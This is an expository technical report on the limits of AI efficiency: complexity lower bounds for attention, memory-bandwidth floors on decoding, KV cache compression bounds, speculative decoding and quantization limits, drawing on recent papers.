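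The attention bounds can be based on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, so they do not need SETH. The bound of Duman Keles and co-authors follows directly from the conjecture. Alman and Song assumed SETH, but their proof starts from approximate nearest-neighbour search, which *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (Chen and Williams, 2019) had shown to be as hard as orthogonal vectors. Replacing SETH with the orthogonal vectors conjecture therefore does not change their threshold. According to Huang and Chen, the conjecture now implies a quadratic bound for attention even if d grows arbitrarily slowly with n. None of these results used 3SUM or APSP.

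### What a conditional bound is worth as a ceiling

Conditional bounds are a poor guide to what self-improving AI can't do, because the AI can try to disprove the conjecture as well as solve the problem. The main evidence for ETH and for the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses had been decades of failed attempts by people to refute them, and all three were refuted within a month. The orthogonal vectors conjecture rests largely on the same kind of evidence.

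When a conjecture is refuted, theorists can sometimes recover the bounds that relied on it from another conjecture. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) recovers many quadratic bounds in geometry from a conjecture about finding four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set, though not the bound for finding three points on a line. Brunner and colleagues recovered many of the bounds based on ETH from an older hypothesis that no algorithm solves SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. That hypothesis doesn't give a quadratic bound for attention, because the argument from SAT to orthogonal vectors depends on exhaustive search being nearly optimal for SAT.

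Fischer compares such hypotheses to signposts because they can show researchers the limits of current techniques, even if they later turn out to be false. On this view, the attention bounds give a developer a reason to try a better approximation or a different architecture before looking for a faster exact algorithm.

Even if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, it doesn't determine how much faster attention could get. It rules out reducing the exponent by a fixed amount, but it allows speedups by any constant factor, and also by factors such as 2^√(log₂ n), which grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. The best APSP algorithm before October had a saving of roughly that form. At 32,768 tokens, 2^√(log₂ n) is about 15. An attention algorithm 15 times as fast would matter a great deal to developers and wouldn't contradict any of these bounds.

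### Memory traffic

The bound on data movement holds without any conjecture. A simple program writes all n² scores to main memory and reads them back. FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced in *FlashAttention* (2022), avoids this. It keeps a block of queries on the chip, loads the keys and values piece by piece, and maintains running totals for the numerator and denominator of the attention formula, so it can discard each score after adding its contribution.

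If fast memory holds M numbers, it has room for about M/d queries at a time. The program has to go through all the keys and values once for each block of queries, or about nd/M times. Each pass moves about nd numbers, so the program moves about n²d²/M numbers in total.

Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention*, proved that FlashAttention's number of transfers between fast and slow memory, counted in Hong and Kung's model, is optimal up to a constant factor when M is at least d². Their bound covers programs that compute every score exactly. Unlike the pebble-game bound for schoolbook multiplication, it also holds for programs that use Strassen's method or any other fast matrix multiplication, because it limits how many scores a program can compute from the numbers that fit in fast memory, whichever operations it uses. For M below d², they found a better algorithm than FlashAttention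 and proved it optimal too.

With d = 128, d² is 16,384. A fast memory of 131,072 numbers, or 256 KB in a 16-bit format, is well above d². For a context of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 134 million transfers per head, or 268 MB. Writing out the scores once would take 2.1 GB. Rubin's memory could move 268 MB in 0.014 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed. Even if the constant factor were several times larger than 1, the arithmetic would still take longer than the transfers, so a program with less traffic would hardly run faster.

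### Ways round the square

All these bounds assume that the program must compute softmax attention, the weighted average defined above. Developers can instead train a model that uses an operation that takes less computation. Only experiments can show whether that model is as capable as one with softmax attention, because the change affects how efficiently the model learns as well as how efficiently it runs.

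Sparse attention computes only some of the attention scores. The simplest kind lets each token attend to a fixed number of recent ones. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in which a small scoring network picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each query and full attention then uses only those. At 131,072 tokens, the main attention step reads at most a sixty-fourth of the context. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as its predecessor. The small network still scores every earlier token, so the work still grows with the square of the context length, but with a much smaller constant.

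Linear attention replaces the exponential with a function that lets queries share sums, as in the polynomial trick above. The model keeps a table of about d by d numbers, updates it after each token, and multiplies each query by it. This takes about 4d² FLOP per token per head, regardless of text length. At 32,768 tokens, softmax attention takes 128 times as many FLOP on average. State-space models such as Mamba, which Gu and Dao presented in 2023, also pass a fixed-size state from token to token, and they learn which information to keep or discard.

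Other models replace attention with long convolutions, in which each output is a sum of earlier inputs with weights that depend only on how far back they are. Programs compute these with the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N operations for N tokens. In November 2026, as Aaronson reported, OpenAI proved that the minimum is N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) for circuits that only add up multiples of their inputs, and that an algorithm achieves it, so the upper and lower bounds on the exponent match, which is rare. For 32,768 tokens, replacing log₂ N with its square root would reduce the work of this step by a factor of about 4 if the constant factors were equal, but the step is already a small part of the total.

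Many recent designs are hybrids of linear and full attention. Kimi Linear, which Moonshot released in October 2025, has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Moonshot reported that it did better than full attention under the same training recipe and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. The remaining full-attention layers still take quadratic time, so on very long texts the design reduces attention arithmetic by a factor of at most four. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used seven linear layers for every full one in a model from January 2025 but returned to full attention in its M2 model that October, saying that its hybrids had fallen short on multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

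### What a faster architecture must give up

If the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, every architecture that runs in subquadratic time fails at some task that a transformer can do. Alman and Yu (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, consider the task of finding the two most similar documents in a collection, where each document is a vector of word counts. They prove that a small transformer can do this and that, if the conjecture holds, no program can do it in n^(2−ε) steps, because such a program could be used to find orthogonal vectors faster than the conjecture allows. The bound therefore applies to sparse attention, state-space models and any architecture an AI might invent, as long as the total running time is subquadratic.

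Models with a fixed-size state have a further limit, which can be proved without relying on a conjecture. A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ texts, so a model asked to repeat an arbitrary text from memory will fail on some texts longer than b bits. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Repeat After Me*, and found in experiments that transformers learned to copy long texts far more easily than state-space models.

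Alman and Yu's result limits one pass over the input in the worst case. A hybrid with a single full-attention layer takes quadratic time, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A linear-time model can spend more time on a hard question by writing a long chain of reasoning or running an ordinary program that compares all the pairs. In both cases, the system does quadratic work only on the questions that need it.

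## How fast can a model generate text one token at a time?

As the first section showed, a chip generating text for a single user spends most of its time waiting for memory, because it must read all the weights a token uses before producing that token. Its memory bandwidth therefore sets a minimum time per token.

### The bandwidth floor

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) calculates the minimum time per token as (W + K)/B, where W is the size of the weights in bytes, K is the size of the KV cache in bytes and B is the chip's peak memory bandwidth. The first section's example model has 17 billion parameters, which take up 34.4 GB at two bytes each. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU needs at least 1.8 milliseconds to read them, so it can generate at most 559 tokens per second for one user. At the same precision, the cache takes about a megabyte per token of context. At 32,768 tokens, the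 cache is as large as the weights, which halves the maximum speed to about 280 tokens per second.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* applies the same formula to a phone whose memory delivers 77 GB per second, running a model with 8 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each. The formula gives 19 tokens per second, about what current flagship phones achieve.

This floor holds for any program that reads every active weight and the whole cache at each step. Nobody has proved that a program must do so for every token.

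### Sharing each reading among users

A server can read the weights once to process tokens for many users. On Rubin, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights only when a step processes more than about 200 tokens.

Users can't share the cache in this way, because each has a different text. *GQLA* (2026) puts the arithmetic intensity of standard attention during decoding at about 1 FLOP per byte, whereas NVIDIA's H800 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. A larger batch doesn't improve this ratio, because each extra user adds another cache to read. In the example model, reading the caches of four users with 8,192 tokens each takes as long as reading all the weights.

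| Users | Tokens per second for each user | Total | Each user, cache one-eighth the size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 447 | 447 | 542 | 542 |
| 4 | 279 | 1,118 | 497 | 1,987 |
| 16 | 112 | 1,788 | 373 | 5,961 |

*Maximum decoding speed of the example model on one Rubin GPU with 8,192 tokens of context per user, calculated from the bandwidth formula.*

With the full-size cache, the total stays below about 2,200 tokens per second no matter how many users there are, although the arithmetic units could handle about 93,000. The right-hand columns assume grouped-query attention, a common design in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, so its cache is a seventh of the full size.

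### Measured speeds

Chen measured three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs, serving one user at a time. With 2,048 tokens of context, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 81 per cent of the maximum speed on the L4 but only 27 per cent on the H100, whose memory is 11 times as fast. Reaching the maximum would therefore make the model about 1.2 times as fast on the L4 and 3.7 times as fast on the H100.

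Part of the H100's gap comes from the time the CPU takes to launch the many small kernels each token requires, which doesn't depend on the speed of the GPU's memory. CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole sequence of kernels and replays it with one command, made decoding 1.26 times as fast on the H100 but only 1.03 times as fast on the L4. Code quality also mattered when Chen stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which should cut the time to read them to about a quarter. On the L4, the 16-bit model took 62 milliseconds per token, and three 4-bit versions took 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds.

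These tests used ordinary PyTorch code, and dedicated serving software does better. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) reports 172 tokens per second for MiMo-7B (about 7 billion parameters) running in SGLang on H200 hardware. One H200 reads 4.8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so if the model used 16-bit weights on a single GPU, it reached about half of the maximum speed this bandwidth allows.

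Dividing a model among more chips combines their bandwidth, but the chips then have to exchange results in every layer. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study, modelled this for Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Using 16 times as many chips, 128 instead of 8, raised the maximum speed for one user only ninefold, from 86 to 776 tokens per second. The study assumes three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each. Over the model's 126 layers, these exchanges take 0.57 milliseconds, more than 40 per cent of the time per token on 128 chips.

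*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) calls this delay the study's most useful finding but advises scepticism about the absolute speeds. The study's baseline chip is supposedly based on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, but its bandwidth is 4 × 10¹² bytes per second, half that of the real B200.

### Online matrix-vector multiplication

A program might be able to prepare the weights in advance so that it doesn't have to go through all of them for each token. The closest problem theorists have studied is online matrix-vector multiplication (OMv). In OMv, a program receives an n-by-n matrix of zeros and ones and may spend any polynomial amount of time preparing it. Then n vectors of zeros and ones arrive one at a time, and the program must multiply the matrix by each vector before it sees the next. The multiplication is Boolean, so an entry of the answer is 1 if the vector and the corresponding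 row of the matrix both have a 1 in the same position.

Multiplying an n×n matrix by n vectors directly takes about n² steps per vector and n³ in total. Under the online matrix-vector multiplication (OMv) conjecture, from 2015, no algorithm can compute all the products in n^(3−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above 0, if the vectors arrive one at a time. If they all arrived together, they would form a second matrix, and a fast matrix multiplication method such as Strassen's would beat n³. The conjectured difficulty comes from having to compute each product before seeing the next vector, as in decoding.

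The conjecture is still open. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted three "hinted" variants, along with the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. In these variants, some of the matrices are narrow and the program receives partial information about later inputs. Their algorithm works for hints of size up to about n^0.12. *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026), written with Claude models, raised this limit to n^0.172. The main lower bounds derived from the hinted conjectures concern sizes around n^0.53, so the refutations don't affect them.

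Some matrices have structure that allows faster algorithms. One measure of structure is the VC-dimension, the largest number of columns in which the rows contain every possible pattern of zeros and ones. A known algorithm takes about n^(3−1/d) steps for matrices of VC-dimension d. Abboud, Akmal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection* that, if the OMv conjecture is true, this exponent is the best possible for d = 2 and nearly the best for larger d. For n = 4,096, ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm would be 64 times faster than one taking n^3 steps at d = 2, but only twice as fast at d = 12, the largest VC-dimension such a matrix can have.

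OMv resembles decoding in that the matrix is fixed, preparation time isn't counted and the vectors arrive in sequence. But real weights aren't limited to zeros and ones, their values come from training rather than from an opponent choosing the worst case, and a small error in the product often doesn't matter. The conjecture also counts computing steps instead of bytes read and allows any constant-factor speedup, so proving it wouldn't show that a server has to read 34.4 GB for every token. The conjecture does suggest that clever preparation of arbitrary weights won't help much, and that developers should look for speedups in the structure of trained models or in ways to process several vectors at once.

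### How small can the KV cache be?

*Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves an unconditional lower bound on the memory that attention needs. Any program that computes attention for n tokens with keys and values of length d needs at least a constant times nd bits of memory, provided that d is at least a constant times log n. This holds even if the program may make random choices and its outputs may be off by a fixed percentage.

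The proof uses a puzzle about communication. Alice has a table with n rows of d bits, and Bob wants to know one of the bits, but Alice doesn't know which. If Alice may send only one message, its length must be proportional to nd bits. Suppose an attention program needed much less memory than that. Alice could feed it n tokens, with the rows of the table as their values and n nearly perpendicular vectors as their keys, and send Bob the contents of the program's memory. Bob would then enter a large query in the direction of the key for the row he wants. Attention would put almost all its weight on that row, and Bob could read the bit from the output. Alice's message would be shorter than the proven minimum, so such a program can't exist.

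The previous section showed that a model with a fixed-size state fails to repeat some long texts. Haris and Onak's bound extends this result to attention, where the program has to recover only one item at a time. They also showed that the bound still holds when most attention weights are zero, as long as the zeros can be anywhere.

For n = 32,768 tokens and d = 128, nd is 4.2 million bits, while a 16-bit cache holds 134 million bits per head. If the hidden constant were 1, the cache would be 32 times the minimum size. But the constants in the proof require keys of length about 1,000 or more for that many tokens, so the theorem describes how memory must grow but doesn't give a usable minimum for a real model.

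Some compression methods, called eviction methods, keep only a selection of tokens. In the worst case, the number they have to keep grows like e^(R²), where R² is the product of the largest key and query vector lengths divided by √d, and d is the dimension of those vectors. In real models these lengths are often 15 to 20, so for d = 128, R² is at least about 20. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, an eviction method would have to keep every token at ordinary context lengths in the worst case.

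Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* that this worst case needs a query that lines up perfectly with a key. In the models they measured, queries never came close to this except with the first token's key, which a program can store separately. For alignments that occur in practice, they proved that the number grows roughly like e^(0.6R²), or about 160,000 tokens when R² is 20. Even this bound guarantees no saving on shorter contexts, so practical methods depend on real text being easier than the worst case.

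*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) describes an eviction policy as a rule for choosing which cache entries to keep within a fixed budget. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, while H2O keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention. Chen and colleagues also cite a method that fills much of its budget at random and is still competitive with more selective policies on reasoning tests. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) helps explain this by proving that a method that ignores the coming queries can't improve on the error rate of simple random sampling, while a method that uses some information about them can. A developer therefore gains most by predicting what the model will look up later.

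Other methods keep every token but store less about each one. In DeepSeek's latent attention, the model saves one short vector per token and layer, and all the heads derive their keys and values from it. The heads also share each read of that vector, which raises the arithmetic intensity. Davies and colleagues calculate that serving 32 users with 128,000 tokens each takes 1.4 TB of memory for Llama 3 405B but 762 GB for DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 is the larger model, with 671 billion parameters. Users whose conversations start with the same instructions can also share one copy of that part of the cache. With latent attention or shared heads, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, as the lower bound requires.

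### Speculative decoding

A large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one, because it reads the weights only once for all of them. Speculative decoding uses this to generate more than one token per reading. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, for example five.
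2. The large model processes all five at once and calculates its own probabilities at each position.
3. The program goes through the draft in order. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, using the amounts by which p exceeds q as weights. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model.

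Every cycle therefore produces at least one token. The text also follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the next token can only be A or B. The draft model gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and the large model 60 and 40 per cent. The program accepts a drafted A three times out of four, so A appears 60 per cent of the time. It always accepts a drafted B, which contributes 20 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, it rejects a drafted A and picks B instead, because B is the only token whose probability the draft model set too low. B therefore appears 40 per cent of the time, so both tokens match the large model's probabilities.

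In practice, the text can still differ slightly. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found differences even when the model always chose its most likely token. They attribute these to rounding, which also changes the output of ordinary decoding when the batch size changes.

If the program accepts each drafted token with the same probability α, a draft of γ tokens yields (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens per cycle on average. For α = 0.8 and γ = 5, that is 3.7. Longer drafts can't raise the average above 1/(1 − α), which is 5 here, and they make the large model do more work on tokens that the program then rejects. *LibraSpec* (2026) proves that if each extra drafted token adds the same checking time, the speed-up first rises and then falls as the draft gets longer.

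| Large model and drafting method | Requests at once | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, small draft model (2022) | 1 | 2–3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE | 1 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE | 128 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, EAGLE-4 | 1 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, EAGLE-4 with DICE | 1 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, EAGLE-4 with DICE | 64 | 1.28 |

*Measured speed relative to ordinary decoding, from Leviathan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zeng and Zanette. Tasks and hardware differ.*

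EAGLE adds a small network that drafts tokens from the large model's internal calculations. DICE, Zeng and Zanette's method, uses the random numbers that help choose tokens. Most systems generate these numbers after drafting, but DICE generates them first so that the drafter can propose the tokens they make more likely to be chosen, without changing the large model's probabilities.

Drafting uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, so the gains shrink when a server is busy. With α = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, the large model performs 1.63 times as much arithmetic per token. At 64 simultaneous requests, two of the methods that Zeng and Zanette tested were slower than ordinary decoding.

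### A proven limit on drafting

*Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (Pankratov and Alistarh, 2025) proves a limit on how much a perfect drafter could gain. This drafter takes no time and has access to all the large model's probabilities, but not to which tokens will be sampled. It can prepare a tree of P tokens, where P is the number the large model can check at once without slowing down. The average number of tokens gained per cycle grows at most in proportion to log P, so each doubling of P raises the limit by only a constant number of tokens.

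That constant depends on how uncertain the model's next token is, measured by entropy. Llama 3.1 8B had an average entropy of 0.683, about the same as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A 60-token tree with two branches at every point is about six levels deep, so the drafter gains about six tokens per cycle. Doubling the tree adds one more. The exact bound for P = 60 is much looser, at 23 tokens per cycle. Zeng and Zanette measured 3.8 tokens per cycle with EAGLE-3 on a model of this type, which leaves room for about a 1.6-fold improvement by the estimate and a 6-fold improvement by the proven bound. Llama 3.3 70B's next token is far more predictable, with an entropy of 0.153, which raises the estimate to 27 tokens per cycle.

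The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty at one point in the text is independent of its uncertainty elsewhere, which Pankratov and Alistarh concede is unrealistic for language. The proof also doesn't cover DICE. A drafter that knew both the probabilities and the random numbers could predict every token, so the theorem's limit would no longer apply. DICE only estimates the probabilities, and it raised the average for EAGLE-3 from 3.8 tokens to 4.7.

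### Which floors need different hardware

Software can lower the floor by reducing the number of weights each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so for a single user it reads only about an eighteenth of its weights at each step. The saving shrinks in large batches, because different tokens use different experts and the server reads most of them. It also shrinks when other delays take up much of the time per token. In Zeng and Zanette's tests with SGLang, a Qwen model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token was only 1.6 times as fast as a model that uses all of its 27 billion, generating 223 tokens per second compared with 136.

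Using a smaller model with the same ability or storing each weight in fewer bits would lower the floor for every batch size. None of the bounds in this section limits how small a model with the same ability could be.

Once a developer has fixed the model, its precision and the drafting method, going below the floor requires more bandwidth. Using more of the existing chips for each user provides some, but it leaves fewer chips for other users, and the delay from exchanging results between chips eventually limits the speed. Further gains require different hardware. Davies and colleagues estimate that memory with at least four times the bandwidth would make Llama 3 405B about three times as fast, generating 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for each user with a long context. *Broadcast, Don't Replicate* (2026) proposes sending the weights through optical fibres to many accelerators at once, so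 that each receives them as fast as it can use them. Davies and colleagues expect that reaching 10,000 tokens per second will also require smaller models, shorter contexts or methods that generate more tokens in parallel.

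## How few bits per number can a model use?

A developer can speed up decoding by storing each weight in fewer bits. This is called quantization, and it rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. A 16-bit format allows 65,536 values, but a 4-bit format allows only 16.

Halving the bits per number halves the bytes the chip has to read. For the attention step in decoding on an H100, a formula in *Optimal Quantization for Matrix Multiplication* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2024) implies that the numbers would have to shrink to about 0.05 bits each before arithmetic took as long as reading them. Quantization can also speed up the arithmetic, because circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Each halving of the bits often doubles a chip's peak arithmetic rate, though real programs gain less.

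### From 32 bits to 4

Developers mostly trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16-bit numbers. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models in BF16, a 16-bit format. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the matrix products in training DeepSeek-V3, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips added circuits for 4-bit formats.

The main 4-bit format on these chips is NVFP4. As *OSFP4* (2026) explains, each group of 16 numbers shares a scale. A 4-bit number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. If the largest number in a group is 0.12, the scale is about 0.02. A weight of 0.053 is 2.65 times the scale, so the program stores it as 3, which stands for 0.06. The scale takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number.

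*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on ten trillion tokens using a 4-bit format. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit methods with 16-bit training over a trillion tokens. With the best 4-bit method, the final loss was less than 1.2 per cent higher than with 16-bit training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81 per cent higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

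Both models needed 16-bit numbers in the last 15 per cent of their layers. When the team used 4 bits in every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Weaker methods often looked better early on, and the ranking did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens. An AI system that searches for better 4-bit methods would therefore need long and expensive test runs.

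The gain in speed can be modest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made training about 20 per cent faster than BF16. Only the inputs to the matrix products had 4 bits, while the weights stayed in BF16 and the optimizer kept a 32-bit copy. The developers also switched back to BF16 after about 4.5 trillion tokens. At peak, a Blackwell chip multiplies 4-bit numbers about four times as fast as 16-bit ones. If the quantized products had sped up fourfold, then by Amdahl's law a 20 per cent overall gain would mean they had taken only 22 per cent of the original time. They probably took much more, and converting numbers to 4 bits offset part of the gain.

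Models tolerate fewer bits per number in use than in training, but small models still lose accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters lost no accuracy with simple rounding to 6 bits, but lost 14.3 and 5.6 percentage points, respectively, with rounding to 4 bits. To use even fewer bits, developers usually train with the rounding in place, so that the model adapts to it. *QuEST* (2025) trained small models stably with 1-bit weights and activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers). According to *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026), the company PrismML has released open models with up to 8 billion parameters whose weights take 1 or 1.58 bits each.

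### The least error that a number of bits allows

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest error that any compression method can achieve with a given number of bits. Suppose numbers come independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. Any method that uses R bits per number has a mean squared error of at least 2^(−2R), so each extra bit divides the minimum error by four. This bound relies on no conjecture, and it holds even for methods that compress millions of numbers together.

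A model needs products of matrices, though, not the matrices themselves. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy proved a lower bound on the error in the product of two Gaussian matrices when a program compresses each separately to R bits per entry. Let D = 2^(−2R). When R is at least 0.906, the error is at least a fraction 2D − D² of the typical squared size of an entry in the product. The best compressed copy of each matrix preserves a fraction 1 − D of its variance. The product of the copies therefore preserves (1 − D)², which leaves an error of 1 − (1 − D)², or 2D − D². Ordentlich and Polyanskiy also constructed a method that achieves this minimum for very large matrices.

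| Bits per number | Minimum error, one matrix compressed | Minimum error, both compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0015% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.78% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 12% |
| 1 | 25% | 44% |

*Squared error in the product of two Gaussian matrices, calculated from the formulas of Ordentlich and Polyanskiy.*

These minimums apply to approximate products, which the bounds on exact multiplication don't cover. But no theorem establishes how much error a language model can tolerate, and training can produce matrices that compress better. If every weight is +1 or −1, one bit per weight stores the matrix exactly. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy's bound becomes weaker the further the entries are from Gaussian.

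### How close practical methods come

Rounding each number separately can't reach the limit. Rounding a pair of numbers to evenly spaced values produces a square grid, but pairs of Gaussian numbers mostly fall inside a circle, so the codes for the corners are largely wasted. *NestQuant* (Savkin, Porat and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a square grid wastes about 32 per cent of its codes and a hexagonal pattern wastes 15 per cent.

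Their method first rotates both matrices in a way that preserves their product but spreads out unusually large entries, making the numbers look more Gaussian. It then rounds eight numbers at a time to the nearest point of the Gosset lattice, a regular pattern of points in eight dimensions. On random matrices with 4,096 rows, the error came reasonably close to the theoretical minimum.

Savkin and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B by its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The original model scored 6.14 (lower is better). With weights, activations and KV cache all at 4 bits, it scored 6.6, compared with 7.3 for SpinQuant, an earlier method. Reducing all three to 3.18 bits worsened the score to 8.0, while reducing only the weights to 3.18 bits worsened it to 6.7.

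Methods for weights alone are even closer to the limit. The method in *WaterSIC* (2026) uses, in theory, at most 0.255 bits per weight more than the minimum for a given error. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) found in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* that GPTQ, a widely used method, comes within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC on Llama 3 8B if the matrices are rotated first. A developer who uses GPTQ with rotation at 4 bits per weight could therefore save at most about 9 per cent of the memory at the same error.

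The formats that chips can multiply directly have more room for improvement. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) estimates that a floating-point format is as accurate as an ideal code with 2.23 more bits than the format's mantissa (the bits that hold a number's digits). A common 8-bit format has three mantissa bits, so it is about as accurate as an ideal 5.2-bit code. Software can use better codes, but it has to decode them before multiplying, which takes about 20 operations per number for NestQuant.

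Better codes can thus save little below today's 4-bit methods. Larger savings would require models that work well despite larger errors.

### When fewer bits cost more than they save

In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off with 465 training runs. Most of their models had 30 to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, at 3 to 16 bits. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and training data.

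In Kumar and colleagues' formula, a model with N parameters at P bits performs like a model with N(1 − e^(−P/γ))³ parameters at unlimited precision. The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term in parentheses is cubed because it applies once each for rounding the weights, the activations and the attention data. Kumar and colleagues assume that training compute is proportional to P, and they find that reaching a given loss takes the least compute at 7 to 8 bits. The formula gives that result when γ is about 3.9.

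| Bits | Parameters needed | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.8 |

*Parameters and cost for the same loss on the same data, relative to 16 bits, calculated from the formula of Kumar and colleagues with γ = 3.9.*

By this formula, going from 16 to 8 bits cuts the cost by 28 per cent, but going down to 4 bits loses most of that saving.

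Kumar and colleagues also rounded models after training. Rounding did more damage to models trained on more tokens per parameter, and beyond some point extra training data made the rounded model worse. This may be because a longer-trained model stores more information in each weight. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) notes that another team independently found the same pattern.

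*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) later found that Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts low-bit floating-point results poorly. With the QuEST training method, 4 bits gave a better trade-off than any higher precision and a slightly better one than 3 bits. The optimum therefore depends partly on the training method, and these scaling laws aren't lower bounds.

*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why 4 bits may work less well in larger runs. It covers tests of 375 combinations of model size, data and precision, with up to 0.9 billion parameters. Its formula fits the results better when it includes an error that neither more parameters nor more data can remove.

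They illustrate this error with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25, in a format that allows only whole numbers. The program computes the gradient at the rounded value but updates an unrounded copy of the weight. When the rounded value is 0, the gradient pushes the copy up, and when it is 1, the gradient pushes it down. The copy keeps crossing 0.5, so the rounded weight is 1 about a quarter of the time. The average squared error is then three times what it would be if the rounded weight stayed at 0.

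In a larger run, the other sources of error shrink and this one remains. Kim and colleagues therefore predict that the best precision rises with computation. If they are right, developers can't assume that the move from 16 to 8 to 4 bits will continue in the largest runs. However, the prediction is extrapolated from models far smaller than the leading ones.

### How much knowledge fits in a parameter

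Another way to look for a floor is to measure how much information a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) trained models on invented biographies. They had chosen every birthday and employer at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information the facts contained. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those that saw it 100 times stored about 1. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training didn't reduce the 2 bits of storage per parameter, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7.

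In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The models stored about 3.5 bits per parameter when trained in 16-bit precision and 3.8 in 32-bit, so doubling the precision added little. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method in a different setup and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter.

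These figures measure how much a particular training procedure stored, and a parameter may be able to hold more. Morris and colleagues note that training may not find the best weights, so their measurements give only a minimum for the true capacity. In *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), models with 50 million parameters and ternary weights (−1, 0 or +1) kept only 6 per cent of the knowledge that 16-bit versions stored. They had learned much more but lost it because training became unstable. A different learning-rate schedule increased the amount they kept by a factor of 4.3. The loss was also easy to miss from perplexity. At 25 million parameters, ternary models stored one-eleventh as much knowledge as 16-bit ones, but their perplexity was only 1.6 times as high.

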